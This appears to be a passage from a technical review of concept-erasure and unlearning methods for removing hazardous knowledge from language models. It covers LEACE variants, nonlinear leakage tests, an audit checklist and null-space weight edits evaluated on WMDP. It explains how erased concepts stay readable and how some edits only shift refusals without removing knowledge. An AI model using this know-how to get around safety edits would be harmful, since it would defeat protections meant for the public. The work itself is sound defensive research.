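Ax = A(Bx)

Applying A to an activation that B has already edited gives the same result as applying A to the original, and the same holds with A and B swapped. Each edited version can therefore be computed from the other. Any linear score of one is also a linear score of the other, and a model fitted to either has the same set of possible predictions.

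Mean projection, LEACE and SPLINCE have the same kernel, so a linear reader refit without a penalty makes the same predictions after any of them. Only an eraser with a different kernel can preserve more of the benign signal for that reader. TC-LEACE has a different kernel, which is why its ratios differ in the example.

The range matters only when the new model is trained with a penalty, such as one on squared weights. After SPLINCE, the benign signal is 4.6 times as large as after mean projection, so the model can produce the same scores with weights 4.6 times smaller. This makes the squared-weight penalty for using the signal about a twentieth as large.

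The choice of eraser also matters when the model's later layers are not retrained after the edit. Those layers were trained on the original activations, and retraining them after each edit usually takes too much compute. Suppose a later layer detects virology using the least-squares readout fitted before the edit, which is proportional to (1, 0.59). The table shows how much of the average difference in this readout's score between virology texts and other texts remains after erasure.

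| Eraser | Share of the original difference |
|---|---|
| Mean projection | 8% |
| LEACE | 11% |
| Oracle LEACE | 24% |
| SPLINCE | 100% |
| TC-LEACE | 84% |

A cut-off at the overall mean would still classify texts identically after mean projection, LEACE and SPLINCE, because all three put the activations on a single line and the score increases in the same direction along it. But a language model compares the scores of many possible next words, so other scores can exceed a virology score that has shrunk to a tenth of its usual size. SPLINCE keeps the score's average size but makes it far noisier. The algebra alone doesn't show whether a smaller score or a noisier one would harm a given network less.

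### Tests of SPLINCE

Holstege and colleagues compared SPLINCE with LEACE and SAL in both situations. To test the one with refitting, they used the biographies experiment mentioned earlier, which removes gender from versions of Bias in Bios that differ in how strongly gender correlates with being a professor. On each version, they fine-tuned BERT to classify professions, applied an eraser to its last layer, and refitted a logistic regression whose penalty they tuned on validation data.

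Gender and profession were uncorrelated in the test set, so a classifier could not benefit from guessing one from the other. The reported results are overall accuracy and accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession, averaged over three runs. A second experiment with the same design used online comments in English, German and French. The eraser removed information about each comment's language and kept information about whether the comment was toxic.

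SPLINCE outperformed the other erasers on Bias in Bios, and it improved fairness where the labels were heavily imbalanced. The theorem implies that this advantage must come entirely from the penalty. SPLINCE probably helps because it enlarges the benign signal, which protects that signal from the penalty. An engineer could get some of the same benefit by applying LEACE and then weakening the penalty.

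The tests on language models are closer to capability removal because they keep the last layer frozen. One benchmark, Winobias, uses sentences with a pronoun that could refer to either of two occupations, and checks whether a model relies on gender stereotypes to choose between them. SPLINCE again outperformed the baselines. Holstege and colleagues report that it removed stereotypes while keeping correlated factual information about gender. This resembles removing weapons knowledge while keeping virology, because the two signals overlap and only one should be removed.

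SPLINCE's success with stereotypes does not show that it can remove a hazard. A stereotype is a tendency to choose one word over another, and weakening it on average counts as success. A person asking for a weapons protocol needs only the within-stratum signal, which SPLINCE leaves in place. Its results are better evidence that preserving Cov(X, W) protects a frozen model's benign behaviour. Preserving it could also be useful in a conditional eraser. If Cov(X, W) lies outside the span of c₀ and c₁, we can require P to send c₀ and c₁ to zero while leaving Cov(X, W) unchanged. In the example, this map has rows (1, 0) and (0.8, 0). It removes the hazard within both strata and keeps the whole average difference of (1, 0.8).

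### Erasing at every layer

Editing one layer may not be enough, because later layers can recompute a concept from whatever remains. *LEACE* introduces concept scrubbing, which applies an eraser to the input of every layer. Fitting all the erasers on the original model would not work, since an edit at one layer changes the activations at all later ones. Scrubbing therefore proceeds in order:

1. Run the labelled texts up to the first layer and fit an eraser to its activations.
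2. Apply that eraser and pass the edited activations on to the next layer.
3. Fit the next eraser to what arrives there, and continue to the last layer.

Storing the activations between steps took up to 500 GB in the paper's experiments. Recomputing them instead makes the amount of computation grow with the square of the number of layers.

The researchers scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven language models with between 160 million and 30 billion parameters. They fitted the erasers on about four million tokens labelled by an automatic tagger and tested the models on another four million. As a control, they removed random subspaces of the same dimension. The table shows prediction loss for four of the models in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last row is the loss from predicting tokens by their overall frequency, without any context.

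| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Random subspace removed | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Removing random directions did almost no harm, so the models depend on the directions that carry part of speech. SAL did more damage than LEACE in all seven models. Both methods delete the same covariance when applied to the same activations, so the range accounts for much of the difference. This is the clearest experimental evidence that the range matters in a frozen network. An experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated how much the models rely on part of speech.

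LEACE's own figures may also overestimate the damage from losing grammatical information. After scrubbing, Pythia 12B and two other Pythia models predicted text worse than token frequencies alone would. Removing only grammatical information should leave a model able to use those frequencies, so some of the damage probably comes from feeding the later layers activations unlike any in training.

Oblique projections have a further problem when used at every layer. They can lengthen vectors, and in early experiments with LEACE the activations in some models grew until the computation failed. SAL, being an orthogonal projection, never caused this. The remedy is to mix the two matrices:

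P′ = αP + (1 − α)Q

where P is the LEACE matrix, Q is the orthogonal projection, and α is chosen so that the total variance does not exceed its original value. Both matrices send Cov(X, Z) to zero, so the mixture does too, and the guarantee survives.

SPLINCE would exceed this limit in the running example, where it multiplies the total variance by more than six. Mixing it with Q would reduce the variance but no longer preserve Cov(X, W) exactly. TC-LEACE stays within the limit in this example. If it did not, the engineer would have to mix it with the orthogonal projection that deletes c₀ and c₁, because a projection that deletes only h would bring back the hazard signal within strata.

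Part of speech is a broad concept that affects every word, so a model can be expected to perform worse when it is erased. *LEACE* calls for tests on much narrower concepts that measure whether the model's behaviour changes as intended. Hazardous knowledge is narrower, so scrubbing it should do less harm to the model's performance on ordinary text, provided that the labels separate it from related benign knowledge at every layer.

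## Finding what can still be read after the edit

After an edit, someone has to check what the activations still reveal about the hazard. Z can stay readable by five routes, and each needs a different response:

- **Imputation:** the activations reveal W, and W is associated with Z.
- **Linear signal within strata:** hazardous and harmless virology texts still have different mean activations.
- **Nonlinear signal:** the means agree, but the activations differ in some other way.
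- **Traces of the edit:** the edit used the hazard label, and the edited activations now depend on it.
- **Error on new data:** the eraser deleted a slightly wrong direction because it had a limited number of texts to learn from.

Training a classifier to predict Z and reporting its accuracy mixes all five together.

### AUROC and the imputation ceiling

He and colleagues measure readability with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the AUC mentioned earlier. It is the chance that a score ranks a random hazardous text above a random harmless one, counting ties as half. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5, however rare hazardous texts are, and a perfect score has an AUROC of 1.

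Imputation alone can produce a high AUROC, such as the 0.90 that W alone gives in the running example. If we pick a hazardous and a harmless text at random, only the hazardous one is about virology in 81% of cases, only the harmless one is in 1%, and the remaining 18% are ties, which count as half. In general, the best AUROC that W alone can give is the imputation ceiling:

0.5 + |δ| / 2

where δ is again the difference in the share of virology texts between hazardous and other texts. If the activations reveal nothing about Z beyond what W reveals, no score computed from them can exceed the ceiling. An attack that exceeds it therefore proves conditional leakage, but an attack that stays below it doesn't prove the absence of leakage.

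A low AUROC can be misleading, as the running example shows. After LEACE, all the activations lie on a single line, and ranking texts by their position on it gives an AUROC of 0.51, far below the ceiling of 0.90. Among virology texts alone, however, reversing that ranking places hazardous texts above harmless ones 81% of the time, and the same is true among the other texts. Before the edit, the best linear score did so 92% of the time. The overall AUROC doesn't reflect this because 81% of all pairs compare a hazardous virology text with a harmless text on another subject, and LEACE has moved those two groups almost on top of each other.

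The conditional AUROC compares only texts that share a value of W, then averages the scores across strata, weighting each by its number of hazardous–harmless pairs. Imputation cannot raise the score, because W is the same for both texts in a pair. The attacker (whatever tries to read Z) receives W along with the activations. This suits capability removal, where the attacker may be a later layer of the model, which can usually detect that a prompt is about virology. The average can still hide one badly protected stratum, so each stratum needs its own AUROC too.

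### Chest X-rays

The main experiment by He and colleagues uses the 19,237 chest X-rays described earlier, in which W is a collapsed lung and Z is a chest tube. In the scenario, a hospital wants to share embeddings, the vectors a neural network computes from images, without revealing whether a patient has a tube, which is evidence of past treatment.

The main network is RAD-DINO, which other researchers had trained on chest X-rays from elsewhere. The team fitted the eraser on one group of patients, trained the attackers on a second and tested them on a third. The attackers were a linear model (logistic regression) and a small neural network. The main figures come from whichever attacker did better on validation data.

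After LEACE, the embeddings pass two standard audits. One audit trains a linear classifier for the tube on the eraser's own fitting data and checks that its AUROC is 0.5. LEACE passes this by construction, so the result doesn't show whether the erasure holds for new patients. The other audit compares an attack on new patients with the imputation ceiling, which is 0.886. The attack reaches only 0.804, so the embeddings appear to reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis.

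An attacker who also knew the diagnosis reached a conditional AUROC of 0.771, with a 95% interval from 0.744 to 0.797. To find out what chance could produce, the team shuffled the tube labels within each diagnosis before training the attacker. They used those runs to set a noise threshold of 0.578, and the real attack scored well above it.

| AUROC | Raw | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
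| Tube, within strata, attacker knows the diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within strata, linear attacker only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The second row shows that TC-LEACE and LEACE leak about equally within strata. TC-LEACE's higher leakage in the first row comes from imputation, which it allows.

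TC-LEACE damages the linear classifier for collapsed lungs much less than LEACE does, lowering its AUROC by 0.042 instead of 0.176. But 73% of LEACE's loss comes from comparing images that differ in whether they show a tube. Under LEACE, the AUROC for telling collapsed lungs with a tube from images with neither a collapsed lung nor a tube falls from about 0.95 to 0.61. In capability removal, this corresponds to recognizing that a hazardous virology text is about virology, which a developer may not mind losing. Recognizing a vaccine paper corresponds to telling collapsed lungs without a tube from images with neither, where the AUROC falls from 0.886 to 0.808 under LEACE and to 0.854 under TC-LEACE. TC-LEACE is still better on this comparison, but by 0.046 rather than the 0.134 in the table.

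Two other image networks gave similar results. After LEACE, the neural-network attacker reached 0.723 on one and 0.731 on the other. TC-LEACE again avoided about three quarters of the linear classifier's loss but did not stop the neural-network attacker. With retrained linear classifiers, SPLINCE differed from LEACE by at most 0.009, as the theorem on erasers with the same kernel predicts.

### Face photographs and the hypothesis that failed

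A single pair of labels cannot show how the results depend on the strength of the association. He and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. They used 85 pairs of attributes, treating one attribute in each pair as W and the other as Z. In the most strongly associated pair, W is smiling and Z is high cheekbones, with a δ of 0.684. The team used four image networks and kept the photographs of 80% of the people unseen until the main experiment.

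After LEACE, a linear attacker scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data and between 0.538 and 0.554 on new people, depending on the network. LEACE hardly affected the attacker that used a small neural network, which scored between 0.863 and 0.903. Within strata, its AUROC averaged between 0.860 and 0.900, so 91.5% to 97.3% of the original advantage over chance remained.

The team predicted that TC-LEACE would reduce the linear classifier's loss on pairs of photographs that differ in the hidden attribute, averaged over all 85 attribute pairs. The average loss fell from 0.011–0.014 to 0.004–0.007. But after correcting for the experiment's twelve tests, the p-values were between 0.056 and 0.109, above the 0.05 limit set in advance, so the hypothesis failed.

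Most of the attribute pairs are only weakly associated, so TC-LEACE has little to gain on them. In the third of pairs with the strongest associations (mean |δ| = 0.226), it removed about two thirds of the loss. It made almost no difference in the middle third and was slightly worse than LEACE in the weakest. This is what the theory predicts, but the team did not plan a formal test of the separate thirds. The best evidence for TC-LEACE's advantage is therefore still one pair of labels on X-rays from one hospital, and exploratory analyses had already used those X-rays.

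### Nonlinear signal in the output layer

Even the final step of a language model is nonlinear enough to use signals that a linear eraser leaves behind. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) studies this step, in which the model computes a linear score for every possible output token from the last activation, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

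Suppose hazardous texts have activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), harmless texts have (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and each is equally common. Both classes have mean zero, so no linear classifier can tell them apart. Now let the model choose among four words, whose scores have these weights:

| Word | Weights | Score at (1, 1) | Score at (−1, 1) | Score at (−1, −1) | Score at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
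| A | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| B | (−1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| C | (−1, −1) | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | (1, −1) | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

The model picks A or C for every hazardous text and B or D for every harmless one, so the chosen word always reveals Z. This is possible even though no single score is correlated with the hazard, because choosing the largest score is a nonlinear operation.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a choice between two words cannot leak a guarded yes-or-no concept. Their proof covers a simplified family of classifiers whose probabilities take only two values. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so the theorem does not apply to it.

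One test used BERT's activations for biographies after RLACE had erased gender from them. A softmax classifier was trained to assign each biography whichever label would best reveal the person's gender. With four to eight labels to choose from, it recovered gender perfectly. Ordinary classifiers trained to distinguish between two professions revealed much less about gender in their predictions. The first result is a worst case. It shows that the information remains in the activations, though a particular model's output layer may not use it.

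The four-point example also shows that Z can be linearly readable within strata when Z and W are uncorrelated. Suppose the first entry is positive for virology texts and negative for the others. A positive second entry then means hazardous among virology texts and harmless among the others. LEACE deletes nothing, but TC-LEACE deletes the second entry.

### Nonlinear erasers

*MANCE* measures how much nonlinear signal remains in text models after erasure. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar tested erasers on 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They erased three concepts: sycophancy, gender, and whether a response is safe. For each concept, they also tracked an attribute they wanted to keep, such as profession when erasing gender or helpfulness when erasing safety. After erasure with LEACE, a newly trained neural network still predicted the erased concept about 19 percentage points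 better than always guessing the most common answer. LEACE reduced the network's accuracy to chance in only 5 of the 39 combinations of model and concept.

Their own method trains a neural network to predict the concept, then calculates which small change to each activation would most affect the prediction. It keeps only the part of that change that lies along directions in which nearby unedited activations vary, so the edited activation still resembles a natural one. It then takes a small step in that direction and repeats, retraining the network every eight rounds. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and a second linear projection that reduces differences in covariance between the classes.

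Accuracy on the retained concept was allowed to fall by at most 3 points. MANCE++ stayed within that limit in 37 combinations and left an average of 0.1 points of leakage in them. A version without the restriction to natural directions stayed within the limit in only 30 and left about 10 points. Linear methods were already enough for sycophancy, so not every concept needed a nonlinear eraser.

These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best stopping point for each run using its results on the test data and tested the method with the same kind of small network that it trains against. He and colleagues note that kernel-based erasers, another nonlinear technique, do not transfer across adversaries. MANCE also has to find neighbours and local directions for every activation in every round, which would be slow if a deployed model had to do it for every token.

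In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train one network to compress an activation into a code and another to reconstruct the activation from the code and the concept label. A penalty discourages statistical dependence between the code and the label. If the reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the label, the code is guaranteed to have lost only the concept. On BERT activations for biographies, the method reduced gender prediction to about chance and kept profession prediction at 74% accuracy. The strongest competing method kept 61% at the same level of gender prediction, despite having the profession labels.

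The guarantee assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the activation, which is clearly untrue of hazardous knowledge. In a simulation, Simai and colleagues made the label depend more and more strongly on one of three hidden factors. The label stayed unreadable at every strength and the two unrelated factors survived, but the related factor disappeared from the code as the dependence grew. If that factor were virology, the eraser would remove it to the extent that it predicts the hazard.

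AI agents have also invented erasers that outperform LEACE against nonlinear classifiers while damaging other information no more than LEACE. But better algorithms cannot avoid the incompatibility theorem, because its nonlinear version applies to any eraser that makes the activations independent of Z. The penalty in Simai and colleagues' method could be calculated separately within each stratum, which would change the target to conditional independence. He and colleagues recommend nonlinear erasure with a conditional target when nonlinear attackers matter, but they did not build such an eraser.

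### How subtracting a regression fit can add information

LEACE, SPLINCE and TC-LEACE each apply the same map to every text. The map's output depends only on the activation, so it cannot add information about Z. Oracle LEACE can add such information, because what it subtracts depends on the label.

Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022), in *Confound-Leakage*, show how badly this can go wrong. Take an activation entry that is always 0 or 1. It equals 1 in 50% of hazardous texts and 51% of harmless texts, so it says almost nothing about the hazard. Now remove the hazard by regression, which for a yes-or-no label means subtracting each class's mean:

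| Original value | After subtraction, hazardous | After subtraction, harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.51 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Both classes now have mean zero, so a linear classifier does no better than chance. But each of the four values occurs in only one class, so a decision tree, which splits data at a series of cut-offs, can identify every hazardous text. In a simulation of this kind, a decision tree's AUROC rose from 0.52 before the subtraction to 1.0 after it.

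The problem also occurs when entries take more than two values. Rounding a continuous variable to one decimal place was enough to cause it, and so were skewed distributions, especially with many variables. Language model activations often have limited precision and thousands of entries, so they could be affected too. Hamdan and colleagues used regression to remove the target label from the data in ten standard datasets, then tried to predict it. On seven of the ten, small neural networks predicted the label better after the removal than before.

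They also give a realistic case, a classifier that diagnoses attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from recordings of 126 people's speech. Depression is associated with ADHD, so the team used regression to remove depression scores from the speech features, and the AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.91. Most of this apparent success came from the removal itself, not from uncovering a true signal that depression had masked. When the team shuffled each speech feature across people before the removal, which destroyed any information about ADHD, the AUROC was still 0.84.

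EleutherAI found the same effect with oracle LEACE. In preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on the edited data often predicted the erased concept better than networks trained on the original data. EleutherAI therefore suggests oracle LEACE for frozen models, which cannot adapt to the traces.

Subtracting the overall mean difference causes a second problem, which even a linear attacker can exploit. As in the running example for oracle LEACE, the subtraction leaves a gap of −δu between hazardous and harmless texts in each stratum. This gap does not depend on v, so even a hazard that originally had no effect on the activations would become readable. If the hazard originally moved the activations by only 0.2, a linear attacker could rank hazardous virology texts above harmless ones 61% of the time before the edit and 87% of the time after it.

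Post-hoc orthogonalization, which other researchers proposed for protecting X-ray embeddings, does this subtraction. When He and colleagues tested it on the chest X-rays, it made the patients' treatment easier to detect instead of hiding it. Given the diagnosis, the neural-network attacker's AUROC for the tube rose from 0.877 to 0.944 with RAD-DINO, and from 0.814 to 0.880 and from 0.803 to 0.946 with the other two networks.

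### Error on new data

On new texts, the sampling error described earlier looks like a linear signal within strata, but fixing it takes more data rather than a different eraser. Refitting the eraser on the same examples under attack can tell the two apart, because a signal caused by sampling error should then disappear.

He and colleagues did this with the chest X-rays. With LEACE fitted on other patients, the linear attacker's AUROC was 0.608 among images without a collapsed lung and 0.604 among those with one. Refitting on the released images reduced these figures to 0.564 and 0.530. Sampling error explains that reduction, and the remaining signal is what LEACE leaves within strata even on the data used to fit it. With TC-LEACE, refitting removed nearly all of the linear signal.

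The neural-network attacker still reached a conditional AUROC of 0.740 after the refitted LEACE and 0.655 after the refitted TC-LEACE. Most of what remained readable in these embeddings was therefore nonlinear, and fitting either eraser on more data would not have removed it.

With a language model, refitting the eraser is useful only for diagnosis, because the developer cannot fit it on questions users have not asked yet.

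### What carries over to language models

He and colleagues experimented only on image embeddings. Their theorems apply to any labeled vectors, including those from text, but their numerical results don't carry over to text. Each X-ray also has a single embedding, whereas a language model computes an activation for every token at every layer, so information that an edit removes from one activation may survive in another.

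*MANCE*'s results make it likely that nonlinear leakage is just as serious in text models, including for safety, the tested concept closest to a hazard. But *MANCE* measured leakage over whole datasets, so its results also include imputation. The earlier LEACE experiment on biographies comes closer to a test within strata, because it compared women and men of the same profession. It still found a gap. An engineer who needs the conditional leakage for virology in a particular model will have to measure it.

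In the privacy setting, an attacker does harm just by reading Z. But a language model's later layers may ignore a signal that a newly trained attacker finds, so a successful attack shows only what the model could still use. A failed attack is weak evidence of safety, because an attacker with a larger network or more training data might succeed.

### Audit checklist

1. **Split the documents three ways.** Fit the eraser on one part, train the attackers on another and test them on the third. Keep all tokens from a document in the same part.
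2. **Count the test documents** in each combination of Z and W, and calculate the imputation ceiling. For the X-rays, He and colleagues required at least 20 test images in each combination.
3. **Check the eraser on its own fitting data.** A linear classifier should get exactly 0.5, overall for a global eraser and within each stratum for a conditional one. Any other result points to a mistake in the code.
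4. **Attack the test documents with W as an input.** Use a logistic regression and at least one neural network, and report the AUROC for each stratum.
5. **Measure the noise.** Shuffle Z within each stratum of the attackers' training data, retrain them and repeat this many times. Results within the range of the shuffled runs are not evidence of leakage.
6. **If the linear attacker succeeds, refit the eraser on the test documents and attack again.** If the AUROC falls to 0.5, collect more documents. If it does not, switch to a conditional eraser.
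7. **If only the neural network succeeds, do not expect a better linear eraser to help.** Try a nonlinear one, or restrict access to the model.
8. **Run the same attacks on the unedited activations.** If an attacker does better after an edit that used labels, shuffle each activation entry across documents, apply the edit and train the attacker again. If it still beats chance, it is reading traces of the edit.
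9. **Measure how well W can be read among harmless documents alone.** For a frozen model, use a classifier fitted before the edit as well as a new one.
10. **Repeat the attacks at later layers,** after running the edited activations through the rest of the model.

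## Carrying the edit into a language model's weights

The erasers described so far change activations while the model runs. Anyone who downloads an open model can delete the code that does this, so a developer who releases a model has to change its weights instead. For a single weight matrix M this is simple. If M reads the activation x, and the eraser replaces x with m + P(x − m), then

M(m + P(x − m)) = (MP)x + M(m − Pm)

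Replacing M with MP and adding a constant therefore has the same effect as erasing M's input. But other matrices that read the same activation still receive the hazardous information until the developer edits them too. The harder problem is that the developer wants to remove an ability, while the guarantees for linear erasers are about a label.

### Concepts and capabilities

So far, "concept" has meant a label that a classifier can read from an activation. A capability is something the model can do, such as troubleshooting a laboratory protocol. To do this, the model has to recall facts, combine them over several layers and write an answer, using parts that also serve other tasks. Deleting the label "hazardous" from an activation might leave the capability intact.

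In *SCALPEL*, Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) investigated what has to change for a model to lose an ability. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix and adds to it the product BA of two thin matrices. Each added matrix had rank 2, so it could read from and write to at most two directions. They trained these additions to the attention and feed-forward matrices of Llama-3.2-1B until the model gave a correct answer and an incorrect one similar probabilities. The targeted abilities included translation, common sense and moral reasoning. They report that the model lost the target ability and kept its others, and that different abilities needed their largest changes in different layers.

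An ability may therefore occupy few directions in any one matrix but still be spread across many matrices. None of the abilities was hazardous. Also, a model that cannot choose between two given answers may still produce the right one when asked an open question.

A direction that a classifier can read may also not be the one that causes the behaviour. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied Pythia 160M, a small language model, early in its training, when it made a systematic mistake. The correct continuation of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", but the model usually preferred the repeated name, ranking the correct name higher on only 31.7% of such prompts.

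A linear classifier could detect from the activation at the second "John" whether the name had already appeared. If the model was using this information to favour the repeated name, subtracting the classifier's direction should have raised accuracy. Instead, accuracy fell to 29.0%, and subtracting four times as much lowered it to 23.0%. Subtracting random directions barely changed accuracy.

Two other edits did help. One replaced the whole activation at that word with random numbers of the same overall size. The other replaced the outputs of 21 attention heads (components that carry information from earlier words to later ones) with their average outputs on sentences without a repeated name. So the activation did contain something harmful, but it was not the direction the classifier had found.

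This was a half-trained model on one narrow task, but the same thing could happen when removing a hazardous capability. A classifier for hazardous content might find the direction a chat model uses to recognize dangerous requests, and deleting that direction could make the model less likely to refuse them.

In other cases, deleting a readable direction partly changes the behaviour as intended. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) deleted one direction at all 80 layers of a model, which reduced the unwanted behaviour from 21 of 50 responses to 9, and from 23 to 5 in a second test. *Refit the Probe* (2026) found that deleting a classifier's direction reduced accuracy more than deleting any of 200 comparable random directions, but did not erase the target.

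*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested which sparse autoencoder features account for the effect of such a direction. Deleting the direction changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of the test statements. Deleting the 16 features most closely aligned with it produced only about a third of that effect. Deleting another set of 16, chosen because the model's output was also sensitive to them, produced two thirds.

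Before changing any weights, an engineer should delete the candidate direction from the activations and measure how the model behaves, using random directions as a control.

### The floor set by retained knowledge

Even a perfect edit would leave some risk, because partialling out removes only what is unique to the hazard. The risk cannot fall below what a user can do with the retained knowledge alone. Suppose a dangerous project has ten steps and eight of them are ordinary laboratory work. An edit that preserves laboratory technique also preserves the model's help with those eight steps. A user who can get the other two elsewhere is hardly worse off than before. A model that reasons well might also work out a missing step from the knowledge it retains.

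This floor applies to every eraser, so a developer can lower it only by retaining less of the benign capability, for instance by giving up some advanced virology along with the hazard.

The floor also affects test scores. WMDP questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. If ordinary biology rules out one wrong option per question, a model with no hazardous knowledge would still score 33%, or 50% if it rules out two. A score of 25% from a model that still knows its biology would then be slightly suspicious, because it suggests the model isn't using knowledge it has.

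### Null-space editing

Instead of estimating the hazard's direction and deleting it, an engineer can start from the benign activations and forbid any change that affects them. The null space of a matrix is the set of vectors that it maps to zero. Null-space editing looks for a weight change whose null space contains the benign activations, so that the change does nothing when the model processes benign text. For one weight matrix M, the procedure is:

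1. Run the model on benign texts and record the activation x that enters M at each token.
2. Average the products xxᵀ over all tokens. Unlike a covariance matrix, this average uses activations without subtracting their mean, because M acts on the whole activation.
3. Find the main directions of that average, which are its eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Keep just enough of them to account for a chosen share of the activations' total squared length, such as 95%.
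4. Put these directions into the columns of a matrix V and calculate N = I − VVᵀ, which removes from any vector the part that lies along them.
5. Choose a weight change D that suppresses the hazard, but apply it as M + DN.

If a benign activation lies entirely along the protected directions, Nx = 0, and so

(M + DN)x = Mx + D(Nx) = Mx

For activations that lie entirely within the protected directions, the matrix gives exactly the same output as before, whatever D is. Real benign activations also have a small part outside those directions. With a threshold of 95%, that part has on average at most 5% of the squared length, which corresponds to up to about 22% of the length. A large D can do noticeable damage through this part. The 5% bound applies only to texts like those in step 1.

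In the running example, harmless virology texts have activations of (1, 0) plus noise with variance 0.25 in each entry. Their average squared entries are 1.25 and 0.25, so the direction (1, 0) accounts for 83% of the total. A threshold of 80% protects (1, 0) and leaves the engineer free to edit (0, 1), the adjusted hazard direction that partialling out would find. A threshold of 95% protects both directions, so no edit is possible.

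The benign texts must not contain the hazard. In the example, 90% of virology texts are hazardous, so an engineer who collected activations from virology texts in general would get a main direction of about (1, 0.95) and would protect much of the hazard along with virology.

### Null-space editing compared with partialling out

Partialling out does not protect unlabelled concepts, such as an academic tone. Null-space editing protects the directions that the benign texts use, so if those texts are also academic, it protects the tone without needing a label.

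A null-space edit also leaves M's output nearly unchanged for each benign text that lies almost entirely along protected directions, and it preserves any nonlinear pattern along those directions. SPLINCE, by comparison, keeps the average difference between virology and other texts but can move individual texts a long way.

A null-space constraint doesn't guarantee that the hazard is removed, whereas TC-LEACE makes hazardous and harmless virology texts linearly indistinguishable on the data used to fit it. The constraint only limits where a change may act, and the hazard may depend mostly on directions that benign texts also use. Regression can still estimate a displacement for the hazard along those directions, because it compares labelled texts, but the constraint forbids any edit along a fully protected direction.

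Fu and colleagues replace the ban with a softer constraint, a penalty on the average squared size of their added matrices' outputs on general text. For a weight change ΔM, the penalty is the average of ‖ΔMx‖² over inputs x from that text. It is large for changes along directions that benign text uses heavily and small along those it rarely uses. This method requires no threshold, but it doesn't completely protect any direction.

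### Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning

Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning (Ronchetti, October 2026) uses null-space editing with benign texts chosen to be as close as possible to the hazard. These texts come from ConceptGuard, a benchmark that pairs each hazardous query with a benign one on the same subject. The method uses the benign queries from 2,076 pairs to define the protected directions and 800 passages on cyberattacks to represent the hazard. Another 519 pairs serve as the test.

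Projected LoRA, one of two variants, adds BAN to the weight matrix, where BA is a rank-8 matrix trained to make the model worse at predicting the hazardous passages, up to a limit. The training objective includes no refusals and no penalty for damage to other text, so N is the only safeguard against that damage.

Closed-form weight surgery needs no training. It finds the main directions of the activations on hazardous passages, in the same way as for the benign ones, and forms the matrix H that projects onto them. The new weight matrix is

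M − MHN = M(I − HN)

This is a linear eraser folded into the weights. However, H contains everything common in the hazardous passages, including ordinary English, not just what distinguishes them from benign ones.

A two-dimensional example shows how the variants differ. Let the protected direction be (1, 0) and the hazard's direction be h = (0.6, 0.8). N reduces h to (0, 0.8). Projecting this back onto h gives 0.64h, so the closed-form edit removes 64% of the hazard's contribution to the output. In general, it removes a fraction 1 − c², where c is the cosine between the two directions. Projected LoRA can learn a change 1.56 times as large and cancel the whole contribution, but it then amplifies everything else along (0, 1) by the same factor. If h lay entirely along (1, 0), neither variant could remove any of its contribution.

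Ronchetti edited only the attention output matrices in the last quarter of each model's layers. These matrices pass on the information that attention has gathered from earlier tokens. In those layers, an average of 8.0% of the dimensions was enough to reach the 95% threshold for the benign queries, compared with 11.7% in the first quarter of layers. An alternative method, which chose the protected directions by how sensitive the model's loss is to each one, protected an average of 16.2% of the dimensions across all layers.

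The 8.0% figure was measured with 100 benign queries, but the edits used 2,076. In another part of the network, the protected share grew from 4.0% with 10 queries to 16.0% with 100 and 26.6% with 500, so the edits probably protected more than 8.0%.

The table shows the results at the 95% threshold. The last column is the share of hazardous test queries that the model answered instead of refusing. All figures are percentages.

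| Model | Edit | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | Hazardous queries answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | None | 41.1 | 57.1 | 30.6 |
| | Projected LoRA | 40.6 | 56.3 | 23.3 |
| | Closed-form | 39.1 | 54.6 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | None | 49.3 | 73.9 | 22.5 |
| | Projected LoRA | 48.0 | 72.9 | 3.9 |
| | Closed-form | 48.2 | 73.2 | 22.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | None | 42.7 | 58.0 | 98.8 |
| | Projected LoRA | 42.1 | 58.2 | 99.6 |
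| | Closed-form | 41.6 | 57.3 | 99.6 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | None | 38.4 | 52.4 | 78.0 |
| | Projected LoRA | 28.1 | 32.3 | 66.9 |
| | Closed-form | 31.5 | 41.1 | 73.2 |

Projected LoRA made Qwen refuse most of the hazardous queries it had previously answered, but hardly changed its hazardous knowledge. SmolLM almost never refused before or after the edit. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers a model towards refusals it could already produce and does not erase the underlying facts. The closed-form edit made Gemma answer more hazardous queries than before.

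### Hazardous and general scores fall together

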